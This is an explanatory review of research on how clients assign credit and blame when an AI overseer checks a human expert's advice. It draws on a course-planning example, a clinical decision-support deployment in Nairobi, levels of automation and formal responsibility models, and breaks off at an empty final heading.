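# How people assign responsibility when an AI visibly checks a human advisor

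## What happens when an AI checks a human advisor in front of the client

People often act on advice from doctors, lawyers, financial planners and university advisors that they cannot check themselves. AI systems now check some of this advice while the expert is still giving it, and in some settings the client can watch. When such a system catches an expert's mistake, or lets one through, the client has to decide whom to credit or blame. The client usually knows little beyond what was visible, such as who looked at the advice, who noticed the problem and who signed off. Research on how people make that judgement is fairly new, and researchers have not settled on one account of it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated advising sessions, mock juries, shared-control driving and mixed teams of people and AI systems.

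### One invalid course, caught three ways

A student plans her next semester with a university advisor over chat. She picks a course that the degree rules do not allow her to take. The advisor overlooks this and carries on. Before the plan is final the mistake comes to light, he replaces the course, and she ends up with a valid schedule. The mistake can come to light in three ways:

- In the rule-book version, the advisor goes back to the rule book, sees that the course is invalid and tells the student.
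- In the advisor-invoked version, the advisor asks an AI assistant to check the plan, and the assistant reports the invalid course.
- In the automatic version, the AI assistant follows the session without anyone asking it to, and flags the course.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) built a course-planning experiment around this example. They call the check "proactive" when the advisor invokes it and "reactive" when it runs automatically, and these labels are easy to get backwards.

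The student is the user, the person who receives the advice. The advisor is the human expert who deals with the user and gives the recommendation. The AI assistant is an AI overseer, meaning an AI system that checks the advisor's work, whether or not it can block anything. (Participants in many experiments are not users in this sense. They read about somebody else's case and judge it as jurors or onlookers.)

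The student sees the checking only through cues, or visible signs. A monitoring cue indicates that someone or something is watching the advice as it develops, such as a notice in the chat window that the assistant is on. A verification cue indicates a check against rules or evidence, such as the advisor typing that he has just looked the course up, or a message from the assistant marking the course as invalid. An authorisation cue indicates who has the final say over what the student receives, such as a schedule that goes out only once the advisor confirms it.

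If the advisor confirms the schedule in all three versions, the authorisation cue stays the same and only the other cues differ. In the rule-book version, the verification cue points to the advisor. In the advisor-invoked version, it points to the AI, though the student also sees that the advisor thought to ask. Only the automatic version includes a sign that an AI was monitoring all along. Engineers would call these different levels of automation, which is roughly how much of a task a machine does without a person. The student can't tell from any of the cues how good the check was, because an assistant that misses half of all invalid courses can come with the same notice as one that misses none.

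### Four possible results

In the example things end well. They need not, because both the AI and the advisor can get it wrong.

| Result | Advisor's draft | AI overseer | Advisor's response | What the user ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught error | Wrong | Flags the error | Corrects it | A valid plan |
| Overruled flag | Wrong | Flags the error | Sees the warning and rejects it | An invalid plan |
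| Joint miss | Wrong | Raises no flag | Notices nothing | An invalid plan |
| False alarm | Right | Flags an error that is not there | Rejects the warning, or gives in to it | The same plan, or a needlessly changed one |

(The rule-book version also ends in a caught error, with no AI involved.)

Only someone who knows the degree rules could say which row a given session belongs in. To the student, an overruled flag looks like a false alarm that the advisor was right to reject, because in both cases a warning appears, he dismisses it, and the plan goes ahead. A caught error looks like a false alarm that he gave in to. A joint miss looks like an ordinary session until she finds out in her last year that she is one requirement short. So the user often learns which of the four happened only much later, if at all.

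### Depending on someone you cannot check

Philosophers call the student's position epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone's knowledge without being able to verify it. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes it as a layman B having good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a proposition p. B's reasons are all about A. They help show that A knows the subject, but they don't strengthen the case for p itself. In the example, p is that the plan satisfies the degree rules. The student believes it because the advisor has the job, seems careful and has a rule book.

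In Hardwig's account, a layperson, B, who relies on an expert, A, can turn to a further expert, C, to vouch for A, but B has then "only extended and refined this reliance". An AI overseer takes the place of C. Hardwig had people in mind, and whether an AI can "have reasons" is a further question, but the student's position is much the same as B's. She now relies on the assistant as well as the advisor, and still cannot assess the plan for herself.

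When experts disagree, Hardwig grants that a layman has no method for deciding between them unless he has some way to rank them. He must either suspend belief or settle the matter on nonrational grounds. The student is in this position when the assistant flags the course as invalid and the advisor overrules it, insisting that the course is fine. What she believes next will depend on how she ranks advisors against software.

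A layman can still judge some things. Hardwig thinks it can be reasonable to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, who is lying or covering for colleagues, or who won't admit a mistake because it would damage a claim to special competence. Such complaints matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself, but the student has little else to go on. She can tell whether the advisor admitted the mistake even if she can't tell whether the course counts toward her degree.

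Hardwig asked what a rational layman ought to do, whereas Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, made a claim about what people are equipped to do. Humans depend heavily on communication, which exposes them to accidental or deliberate misinformation. Sperber and colleagues argue that people have a suite of cognitive mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against it. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the basic tenets of this account, and Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that speakers' honesty is itself largely an effect of hearers' vigilance.

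Kim and colleagues infer from this work that if people assess an informant's competence and response to error, a visible check or correction can serve as evidence that someone is taking care over the truth of the advice. They also cite earlier findings that errors are especially damaging when people read them more as a sign of poor self-assessment than as isolated slips. So it may matter a good deal whether the advisor had sounded certain about the course. Watching how he handles the mistake is probably about the best a student in this position can do.

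### What "responsible" can mean

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility of people who work with automated systems. Role responsibility concerns assigned duties. In all three versions of the example, the advisor's job is to get plans right. Causal responsibility is how much an agent's actions determined the outcome, apart from blame or duty. It differs between the versions, since the advisor produces the whole correction in the rule-book version but does little more than accept it in the automatic version. Legal responsibility is liability, for example for the cost of an extra semester if the invalid course had stayed in the plan. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise.

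Douer and Meyer argue that automation tends to separate role responsibility from causal responsibility. Sometimes an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out, or has the authority but works with a system too opaque to control. In a less obvious case, the operator is allowed to override any decision the system makes but hardly changes the likely outcomes, because of how the system and its environment behave. A court might still hold that operator fully liable.

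Epistemic responsibility means being answerable for whether one properly knew a claim, checked it, and corrected it where it was wrong. Role responsibility comes closest to this, since checking is part of the advisor's job, but a job description establishes who should check and doesn't establish how well they did it. The idea of epistemic responsibility is most useful when the outcome doesn't reflect how carefully someone acted. In the example, the student gets a valid schedule and has no harm to sue over, even though the advisor approved a course without looking it up. Conversely, an advisor could look up every course in a rule book that contains a misprint and send out an invalid plan without having been careless.

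Trust is distinct from responsibility. Kim and colleagues treat it as a judgement that an advisor will help achieve the user's goals under uncertainty, so it concerns the next plan as much as this one. The student could hold the advisor wholly responsible for the slip and still trust him because he was honest about it. She could also lose trust in a trainee whom she does not blame at all. This distinction limits what one can conclude from the experiments, because few of them measure epistemic responsibility directly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred where participants placed responsibility from ratings of trust in the advisor, the assistant and the two as a team.

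### Blame when nobody meant any harm

The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed the Path Model of Blame, in which the way people arrive at blame depends on whether the harm was intentional. Advisors rarely put students on invalid courses on purpose, so the path for unintended harm applies here. On that path, people first consider causation (whether the party contributed to the harm), then obligation (whether it had a duty to prevent it), and then capacity (whether it could have prevented it). They blame a party less if it could not have prevented the harm than if it could have but didn't.

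Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, turned these factors into yes-or-no questions about the victim, the company that deployed the AI and the person who used it. They used the questions in an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. The factors reliably predicted the relative fault jurors assigned to the three. This is encouraging for the model, but the participants were onlookers assigning legal fault, and no scenario involved an advisor supervised by an AI.

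Applying the model to the student's case requires a harm, so suppose there is a joint miss in the automatic version, where neither the advisor nor the AI notices the invalid course and she graduates a semester late. She contributed by picking the course, and perhaps she had some duty to read the rules of her own degree. But she had little capacity to catch the error, which is what epistemic dependence means. The advisor is a candidate for blame on all three counts, because he let the course through, had a duty to check it, and could have opened the rule book. The AI overseer is harder to judge. It contributed only by failing to flag the course. Some people would say that software cannot have obligations and that the duty belongs to the university that installed it. The AI's capacity to catch the error depends on whether it had the relevant rule, and the student does not know whether it did.

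If the AI had flagged the course and the advisor had overruled it, he clearly could have prevented the harm, because the warning would have been on his screen.

### A real case: AI Consult in Nairobi

AI systems already check professionals in ordinary practice. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool based on a large language model, to check for errors in what clinicians enter into patients' electronic records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. The February 2024 version was an advisor-invoked check, in which the clinician clicked a button to get feedback. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The January 2025 version runs automatically in the background whenever the clinician leaves one of the main fields of the record, such as diagnosis or medications,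 and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician doesn't have to change anything.

Penda gave the automatic version to roughly half its clinicians in a study of 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who did. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The warnings did not work by themselves. Early on, clinicians with AI Consult ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly. The rate fell to 20% after Penda made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against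 their peers.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial at the same network. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the rate of treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly. The trial also provides a rare count of how often clinicians follow warnings. Expert reviewers judged 918 of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, which is the trial's closest measure of false alarms. Clinicians did not follow the advice in 232 cases, so overruling a flag is routine in these clinics. Even if those cases included all 82 alerts that the reviewers rated neutral or worse, clinicians did not follow at least 150 sound warnings.

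Agweyu and colleagues report that patients never saw the interface. When patients agreed to take part, they learned that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but not whether their own clinician was using it. The timing of the checks also kept corrections out of view. Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and was uncomfortable taking them back. Penda therefore moved the check to before the clinician explained the next steps. Satisfaction was the same in both arms of the trial, which is unsurprising because patients couldn't tell which arm they were in.

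NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an error caught at one of the clinics. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, was seeing a four-month-old boy with what she took to be a cold when a yellow box on her computer prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the AI and says she would otherwise have sent him home. Unless she told them about the yellow box, his family would have seen her listen to his heart without knowing that the AI had prompted it.

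## The view that responsibility follows the visible division of roles

The family in Nairobi could hardly have credited anyone but Njeri, because she was the only one they saw checking the boy. One view is that people always judge roughly this way, deciding who is answerable for advice from the roles they can see, meaning who watches, checks and approves. If so, two advising sessions could produce exactly the same plan, yet the student could credit and blame different parties. Kim and colleagues suggest that this can happen when people and AI systems work together, because users may read the same result differently if someone else seems to have checked or approved it.

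The view is easiest to believe when everyone involved is human. Suppose a trainee lawyer drafts a letter with a wrong deadline, and a senior colleague spots the mistake before the letter goes out. If the trainee had asked her to check it, most clients would probably give him some credit for knowing his limits. If she routinely reads every letter, the credit goes to her, and perhaps to the firm for requiring this. The trainee's mistake and the letter the client receives are the same in both cases.

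Judging by roles is also sensible for someone in the student's position. She can't assess the plan or see how much each party contributed to it, but she can often see who had which job. Organisations assign duties by role, so visible roles are usually a decent guide to who was meant to do what. They also bear on obligation and capacity, two of the factors in the Path Model of Blame. A notice that the assistant is monitoring the session suggests that the assistant has an obligation to catch invalid courses, or that the university took on that obligation by installing it. An advisor who has to confirm the schedule has the capacity to stop it.

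### From undersea vehicles to ten levels of automation

The vocabulary of roles comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' manipulators and sensors. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a computer runs the vehicle by itself for short stretches while a person sets the task, watches, and steps in when necessary. Such a system is neither manual nor automatic, so it helps to have some way of describing the cases in between. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, it runs roughly like this:

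1. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
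9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Up to level 6, the scale is mostly about authority. It starts with a person who decides everything and gets to one who can only object in time. From level 7 the computer acts regardless, and what changes is how much the person finds out. So visibility has been part of the idea for a long time, but it is visibility for the operator. The scale has no place for a third party like the student, who watches an operator and a machine work together. (Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.)

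A single number also can't show when a machine does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four functions that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to any degree, and the degrees can differ within one system.

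The automatic version of AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi clinics, is an example of such a combination. It is highly automated for the first two functions, much less so for the third, where the clinician still decides, and not at all for the fourth.

### The student's session on the four functions

If the task is to catch and fix the invalid course, the three versions of the student's session divide up as follows:

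| Function | Rule-book version | Advisor-invoked version | Automatic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Advisor opens the rule book | AI reads the plan when the advisor asks | AI follows the whole session |
| Analysing it | Advisor compares the course with the rules | AI compares the course with the rules | AI compares the course with the rules |
| Selecting an action | Advisor decides to replace the course | Advisor decides to replace the course | Advisor decides to replace the course |
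| Carrying it out | Advisor changes and confirms the plan | Advisor changes and confirms the plan | Advisor changes and confirms the plan |

The largest difference is between the rule-book version and the other two. The two AI versions differ only in the top row, and even there the AI does similar work in both. This is a bit of a problem for the role view, which is meant to explain why the student would judge the two AI sessions differently.

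The two versions look further apart if the task is the check itself. In the advisor-invoked version, the advisor alone decides whether a check happens, which is level 1 on the scale. In the automatic version, nobody makes that decision during the session, and the AI just checks and reports, which is more like level 7. Kim and colleagues describe their versions in these terms, saying that the advisor keeps authority over when verification happens in an advisor-invoked check, while the AI has "more independent monitoring authority" in an automatic one.

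A student might not think about it this way. If she mainly cares about who noticed the bad course and who fixed it, the answers are the same in both AI versions. The role view depends on her also caring about who started the check.

The engineering terms are also slightly awkward here because Sheridan and Verplank described a person supervising a machine, while in the student's session a machine checks a person. The closest job that engineers in this tradition gave to computers is probably backup, where the computer stands ready in case the operator fails.

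### When outsiders can't tell who did what

A related account concerns how well people can see the roles, which Kim and colleagues call procedural visibility. At high levels of automation a person may still be doing a good deal, but this can be hard to see from outside, so users can't separate the person's contribution from the system's. Suppose the assistant flags the invalid course and a replacement appears four seconds later. The advisor may know the degree rules well and have picked the best substitute from memory, or he may have clicked on the top item in a list. The student sees the same thing in both cases. Kim and colleagues don't think this has to reduce trust, but they expect it may change whom users hold responsible for errors and corrections.

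This claim and the one about roles can lead to opposite predictions for an automatic check. If the roles are clear, the student can see that the AI noticed the problem, and the AI should get the credit. If automation has blurred the roles, she doesn't know whom to credit. She might credit the advisor and the AI as a team, or credit the person she was talking to by default.

Which of these applies probably depends more on the interface than on the level of automation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, messages and visual feedback marked the invalid course, so participants could see what the AI had done. That makes their automatic condition a reasonable test of the claim about roles but a poor test of the claim about blurring. In Nairobi, the check was just as automatic, but patients could clearly see the clinician and not the AI, so high automation can hide the AI's part as well as the human's.

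### What a system has and what it displays

Visible roles can also give the wrong impression. In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024) distinguish the qualities an AI system has from those an observer infers from its behaviour. They say the observer starts with a mental model of how a task should go. If the system's behaviour fits that model, the observer feels less uncertain and infers that the system has the qualities the task requires. In their example, people will doubt that a robot can pour water into a glass if it moves awkwardly, even if it has all the necessary parts.

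They then put this into formulas. Intrinsic trustworthiness, $T_i$, is the share of the necessary qualities that the system has. Perceived trustworthiness, $T_p$, depends on how the behaviour that the observer sees, $B$, compares with the behaviour she expects, $\phi$:

$$T_p = \frac{B}{\phi} \cdot u, \qquad u = \exp(-\gamma\,|B - \phi|)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how sensitive she is to a mismatch. Bisconti and colleagues call $u$ perceived uncertainty, but it rises towards 1 as the mismatch disappears, so it works more like confidence. Overall trustworthiness then depends on the gap between the two:

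$$T = \frac{1}{1 + |T_i - T_p|}$$

Suppose the student's assistant has half the qualities it needs, so $T_i = 0.5$, but a reassuring notice in the chat window leads her to assume it has all of them, so $T_p = 1$. Then $T$ is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If the assistant had none of the qualities and she correctly assumed it had none, $T$ would be 1, the highest possible score. So $T$ seems to measure how closely her perception matches the assistant's actual qualities, not how trustworthy the assistant is. But a mismatch matters a lot here, because if the student assigns responsibility by visible roles, a notice about monitoring could lead her to hold the AI responsible for a check it was never able to do properly.

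Bisconti and colleagues suggest that three impressions shape what the observer expects. The first is how transparent the system seems. The second is agency locus, or whether the system's way of working seems to come from people or from the machine itself. The third is human oversight, where a person checks the system's output and filters it if necessary. They think oversight reassures users because people are easier to understand and predict than machines.

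Bisconti and colleagues consider a human overseeing an AI, which is the reverse of an AI checking a human advisor. Their reasoning might still apply when the advisor reads the AI's flag and accepts it, because he is then checking the AI, and his agreement could make the AI look more reliable. But their reasoning gives no grounds for thinking that an AI check would make the advisor look better. They also acknowledge that their model covers only one AI system and one observer, and that they had not yet tested it experimentally. Their distinction is useful, but they provide no evidence about how people divide responsibility between an advisor and an AI.

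In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) similarly distinguish an AI model's actual performance from the performance figures that users see. They also treat the soundness of the model's process as a separate basis for trust, alongside its ability and the intentions behind it. This slightly supports the role view, since it means a user can have good reason to care how a plan was made even when the plan is correct.

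People may also differ in the role they initially give an AI. For *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction*, Yang and Ma (2025) interviewed 31 academics about using AI in research and teaching. They found five types of relationship: instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration, authority displacement and epistemic abstention. Judging by these names, some academics treated AI as a tool or a partner, while others let it take over some of their authority or kept it away from questions of knowledge. Yang and Ma describe these roles as dynamic and dependent on context.

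Kim and colleagues cite this study to support the idea that people's judgements of authority and responsibility depend on context. The support is rather indirect, because the academics were talking about AI they used themselves, not about watching an AI check somebody else. In a later version of the study, *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, Yang and Ma list the epistemic attributes they coded (assessment perspective, trust type and the human's epistemic status), and responsibility is not among them.

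The study may even pose a problem for the role view. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes the five types as varying with task, domain and expertise. If so, two students with different backgrounds could watch the same session and disagree about the assistant's role. The same cues would then lead to different judgements, and an experiment that averaged over the students might find no effect of roles.

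### What the view predicts

For caught errors, the role view leads to two predictions, and Kim and colleagues adopted both as hypotheses. The first is that a visible AI check should move some trust from the advisor to the AI, or to the two as a team, and that an automatic check should move more than one the advisor invokes, because the AI is monitoring independently. The second is that either kind of check should reduce the penalty for the advisor's mistake, and Kim and colleagues expected the automatic one to reduce it more. A student who sees an advisor make a mistake without any AI around mainly learns that the advisor is fallible, but if an AI catches the mistake, the student also learns that there is a safeguard.

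The prediction about credit follows fairly directly from the view, but the predicted ranking of the penalties does not. An advisor who asks for a check has done part of his job, and Kim and colleagues note that this may come across as responsible use of a tool. An advisor who is interrupted by an automatic warning hasn't done that part, so the advisor-invoked check should protect him better. The view predicts the opposite ranking, which requires assuming that once an AI monitors everything, the student regards checking as the AI's job and the advisor's lapse matters less. Either could be true, so if an experiment found no difference between the two kinds of check, it could mean that roles don't matter or that these two effects roughly cancel out.

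The view also makes predictions about errors that get through. When both the advisor and the AI miss an error, the AI (or whoever installed it) should take more of the blame if its job was to monitor the whole session than if it only ran a check at the advisor's request. When the AI flags an error and the advisor overrules it, most of the blame should go to the advisor, who saw the warning and had the final say. Kim and colleagues' experiment tests the predictions about caught errors, while an experiment on double reading in radiology is relevant to missed ones.

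### What the engineering model was for

The engineering literature supports the role view less than the citations might suggest. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote their model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Their main criterion is how a design affects the performance of the people who work with it. Secondary considerations include the automation's reliability and the consequences of a bad decision. They stress that automation changes what people do and can create new demands for coordination, but they are writing about operators.

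Kim and colleagues credit the 2000 paper with the point that high automation can obscure what the human is still doing, but that point is not in the paper. It describes nearly the opposite problem, in which operators who leave decisions to a machine may lose track of what the machine and its surroundings are doing. It also doesn't explain how a client or an onlooker would decide whom to hold accountable.

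The link between levels of automation and a client's judgement of responsibility is a reasonable hypothesis that later researchers added. If a designer gives an AI more authority and people can see this, they may well hold the AI more responsible. But the student, rather than the designer, decides whom to blame. For her judgement to follow the division of roles, she has to notice it, take it as a division of duties, and give it more weight than the fact that the advisor got the course wrong.

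## The view that responsibility follows actual influence on the outcome

Another view is that people credit and blame each party for what it actually contributed, and that visible roles matter only because they help people work this out. If the advisor would have found the invalid course by himself, the assistant deserves less credit for the valid plan, however prominent its notice in the chat window. Some versions of the view describe how people judge, while others say how they should. The doctrine of comparative responsibility in tort law is a version of the second kind, since it divides damages among the parties in proportion to their contributions.

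Testing this view requires a definition of contribution, and researchers have proposed two different ones. One measures how far an act was from being decisive in a single case, while the other uses many cases to measure how much of a person's decisions cannot be predicted from a machine's output.

### How close an act came to being decisive

The obvious way to find out whether an act contributed is to ask whether the outcome would have been different without it. This fails when there were more contributions than necessary. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Taking away any one vote changes nothing, yet the votes clearly elected him. They therefore also consider situations that differ a little from the actual one, and define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

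$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on that act. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each vote scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election $N$ is 0, and each winning vote scores 1. Anything that is not a cause of the outcome scores 0. Because an act is "pivotal" when the outcome depends on it, researchers often call this the counterfactual pivotality model.

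Suppose the automatic check flags the student's invalid course and the advisor missed it. Without the flag, the course would have stayed in the plan, so the flag is decisive for the valid plan and scores 1. If the advisor had also caught the error, the flag would be decisive only if he had missed it. That is one change, and the same reasoning applies to his catch, so the flag and the catch would each score 1/2.

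The scores apply to individual acts rather than to people. An advisor who noticed nothing scores 0 for noticing but still scores 1 for accepting the flag, because the plan would have stayed invalid if he had refused.

When the advisor overrules the AI's flag, his refusal gets a responsibility score of 1 for the invalid plan and the AI's warning gets 0. When both miss the problem, the advisor's failure to open the rule book scores 1, and the AI's silence also scores 1 if he would have acted on a flag. If he habitually dismisses every flag, the AI's silence scores only 1/2, because his habit would also have had to change for a flag to help. The scores therefore don't have to add up to 1, and they don't determine how the advisor and the university should split the cost of an extra semester.

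Timing also makes contribution hard to judge. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. They give Suzy's throw a score of 1/2 and Billy's 0. By the same reasoning, if the assistant flags the course just before the advisor would have looked it up, the flag gets 1/2 and the advisor's intention gets 0. If he had no such intention, the flag gets 1. The student sees the same session either way, so she can't work out the score even if she wants to judge by contribution.

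*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that $1/2^N$ may sometimes be closer to intuition. With one advisor and one AI, the choice of formula hardly matters, because both give 1 when $N$ is 0 and 1/2 when $N$ is 1.

People's judgements resemble the model's scores to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The pivotality model predicted how much responsibility participants gave each player better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, ran three experiments on blame in groups and found that people were also sensitive to how many different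 ways an agent could have become pivotal, whereas the formula uses only the shortest way.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) later refined this view by proposing that people combine pivotality with criticality, which is how important an agent seems for the outcome before anyone has acted. The model explained earlier results, and a new experiment that varied both factors supported it. If this carries over to advice, a notice that the assistant monitors every plan could make the assistant seem more important to the outcome, and so more responsible, even in a session where it does nothing. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments concerned groups working on joint tasks, not clients judging an expert.

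### What the advisor knew, or should have known

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame. They say a doctor's treatment may be fully responsible for a patient's death, but the doctor should perhaps not be blamed if he did not know that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected the act to have, given what the agent knew beforehand. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and no marksman knows which, the marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have responsibility 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

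Suppose the advisor overrules a flag that, given his information, has a 30% chance of being right. If the flag turns out to be right, his refusal has responsibility 1 for the invalid plan, but his blame is only 0.3. Chockler and Halpern add that in legal arguments the relevant knowledge may be what the agent should have known. If the advisor could have settled the question by opening the rule book, he arguably should have known that the flag was right, and his blame rises to 1. This is probably the closest either formal approach comes to epistemic responsibility, though somebody still has to decide what he should have known. The definitions also deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to him, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral questions.

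### An advisor's share over many plans

Douer and Meyer see limited use for the pivotality model in systems that combine people and machines. It needs a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas designers have to think about cases that have not happened yet. It also works best when agents can fully replace each other or fully depend on each other, and people and machines mostly do neither. Their own model, ResQu, uses information theory to calculate the human's unique share in determining the final decisions. For a system that only flags or doesn't flag, it comes down to

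$$\text{human responsibility} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

where $Z$ is the final decision, $Y$ is the automation's output and $H$ is entropy. (The full version also takes in whatever the machine sensed and analysed along the way, following the four-stage model of automation.)

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a result before learning it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The formula is $H(Z) = -\sum p(z)\log_2 p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of each possible decision. $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the decision that remains once one knows the machine's output. The advisor's share is 0 if his decision can be predicted exactly from the flag, and 1 if the flag doesn't help predict it at all.

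Suppose the assistant flags 20% of plans, and the advisor rejects 90% of the flagged plans and 5% of the others. The calculation goes as follows:

1. He rejects 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of all plans. The entropy of a 22–78 split is about 0.760 bits.
2. For flagged plans, the 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits. For unflagged plans, the 5–95 split has an entropy of 0.286 bits.
3. The average uncertainty that remains is 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286, or about 0.323 bits.
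4. The advisor's share is 0.323 / 0.760, or about 0.42.

If the software blocks every flagged plan automatically, those plans no longer involve any uncertainty, so only 0.8 × 0.286, or 0.229 bits, remains. The overall rejection rate rises to 24%, which has an entropy of 0.795 bits. The advisor's share, which now comes only from the unflagged plans, falls to about 0.29. If he instead keeps his full authority but always follows the assistant, his share is 0.

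This is where the model differs most from the role view. An advisor with a share of 0 may still read every plan, confirm it and send it under his own name, so the student sees the same authorisation cue as before. Douer and Meyer also found that, timing aside, the human's share can be the same whether a person has to approve each action or can only veto it, although someone judging by roles would see these as different amounts of authority.

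ResQu measures how independent a person's influence is, regardless of how good it is, and this has some odd consequences. An advisor who rejects 22% of plans at random, without reading them, gets a share of 1. If the advisor and the assistant are both always right, his share is 0, because the flags predict his decisions perfectly. The pivotality model would give each of them 1/2 for every error that both caught.

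Douer and Meyer calculated what share of the responsibility an ideally rational person would have, depending on how well the person and the machine can tell the two kinds of case apart. If the machine's ability is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20%. If their abilities are equal, the person's share is between 40% and 60% when both are good and between 60% and 80% when both are poor, because there is less to gain from listening to a poor machine.

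### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave and feel as the model predicts. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played quality-control workers, judging from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. Half the students had an easier version with less overlap. A red or green square showed an alert system's classification of each item. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly. They did 100 rounds with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice.

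Theoretical responsibility is the share of responsibility an ideally rational user would have. Measured responsibility is calculated by putting the students' actual decisions into the formula. Felt responsibility is the average of three ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | Alert system | Theoretical | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
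| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap was among students who had the hard task and the accurate system. They should have relied on the system almost entirely but kept about half the influence for themselves, and would have scored better by copying the square. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence.

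In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One had the same priorities as the students. The other was far more cautious, catching 99.6% of defective items but also flagging 65% of the good ones. The model predicts that people should rely on themselves much more when a system's priorities differ this much from their own, and the students did. Their measured share was 85% with the cautious system (73% predicted) and 43% with the other (12% predicted). Felt responsibility was 4.2 with the cautious system and 2.3 with the other.

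Across the six combinations of task and system in the two experiments, average measured responsibility correlated at 0.98 with the theoretical values and at 0.943 with felt responsibility. This is good evidence that people notice when a machine is doing most of the work. But a correlation across six averages shows only that the measures rise and fall together, and it can be nearly perfect even when one prediction is off by 34 percentage points.

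"Felt responsibility" is also a slightly misleading name. The three questions covered whether students had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. These are all about contribution rather than being answerable for a mistake, so the results don't show that people feel less answerable when a good machine helps them.

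The students' sense of their own contribution also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed. Perceived system quality accounted for about half of the indirect effect on felt responsibility in the first experiment and about three quarters in the second. The student with the invalid course can likewise form an impression of the assistant but has no way to measure its contribution. If she judges as these participants did, she might think the advisor had less influence on the outcome merely because the assistant seems competent.

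### Judging somebody else

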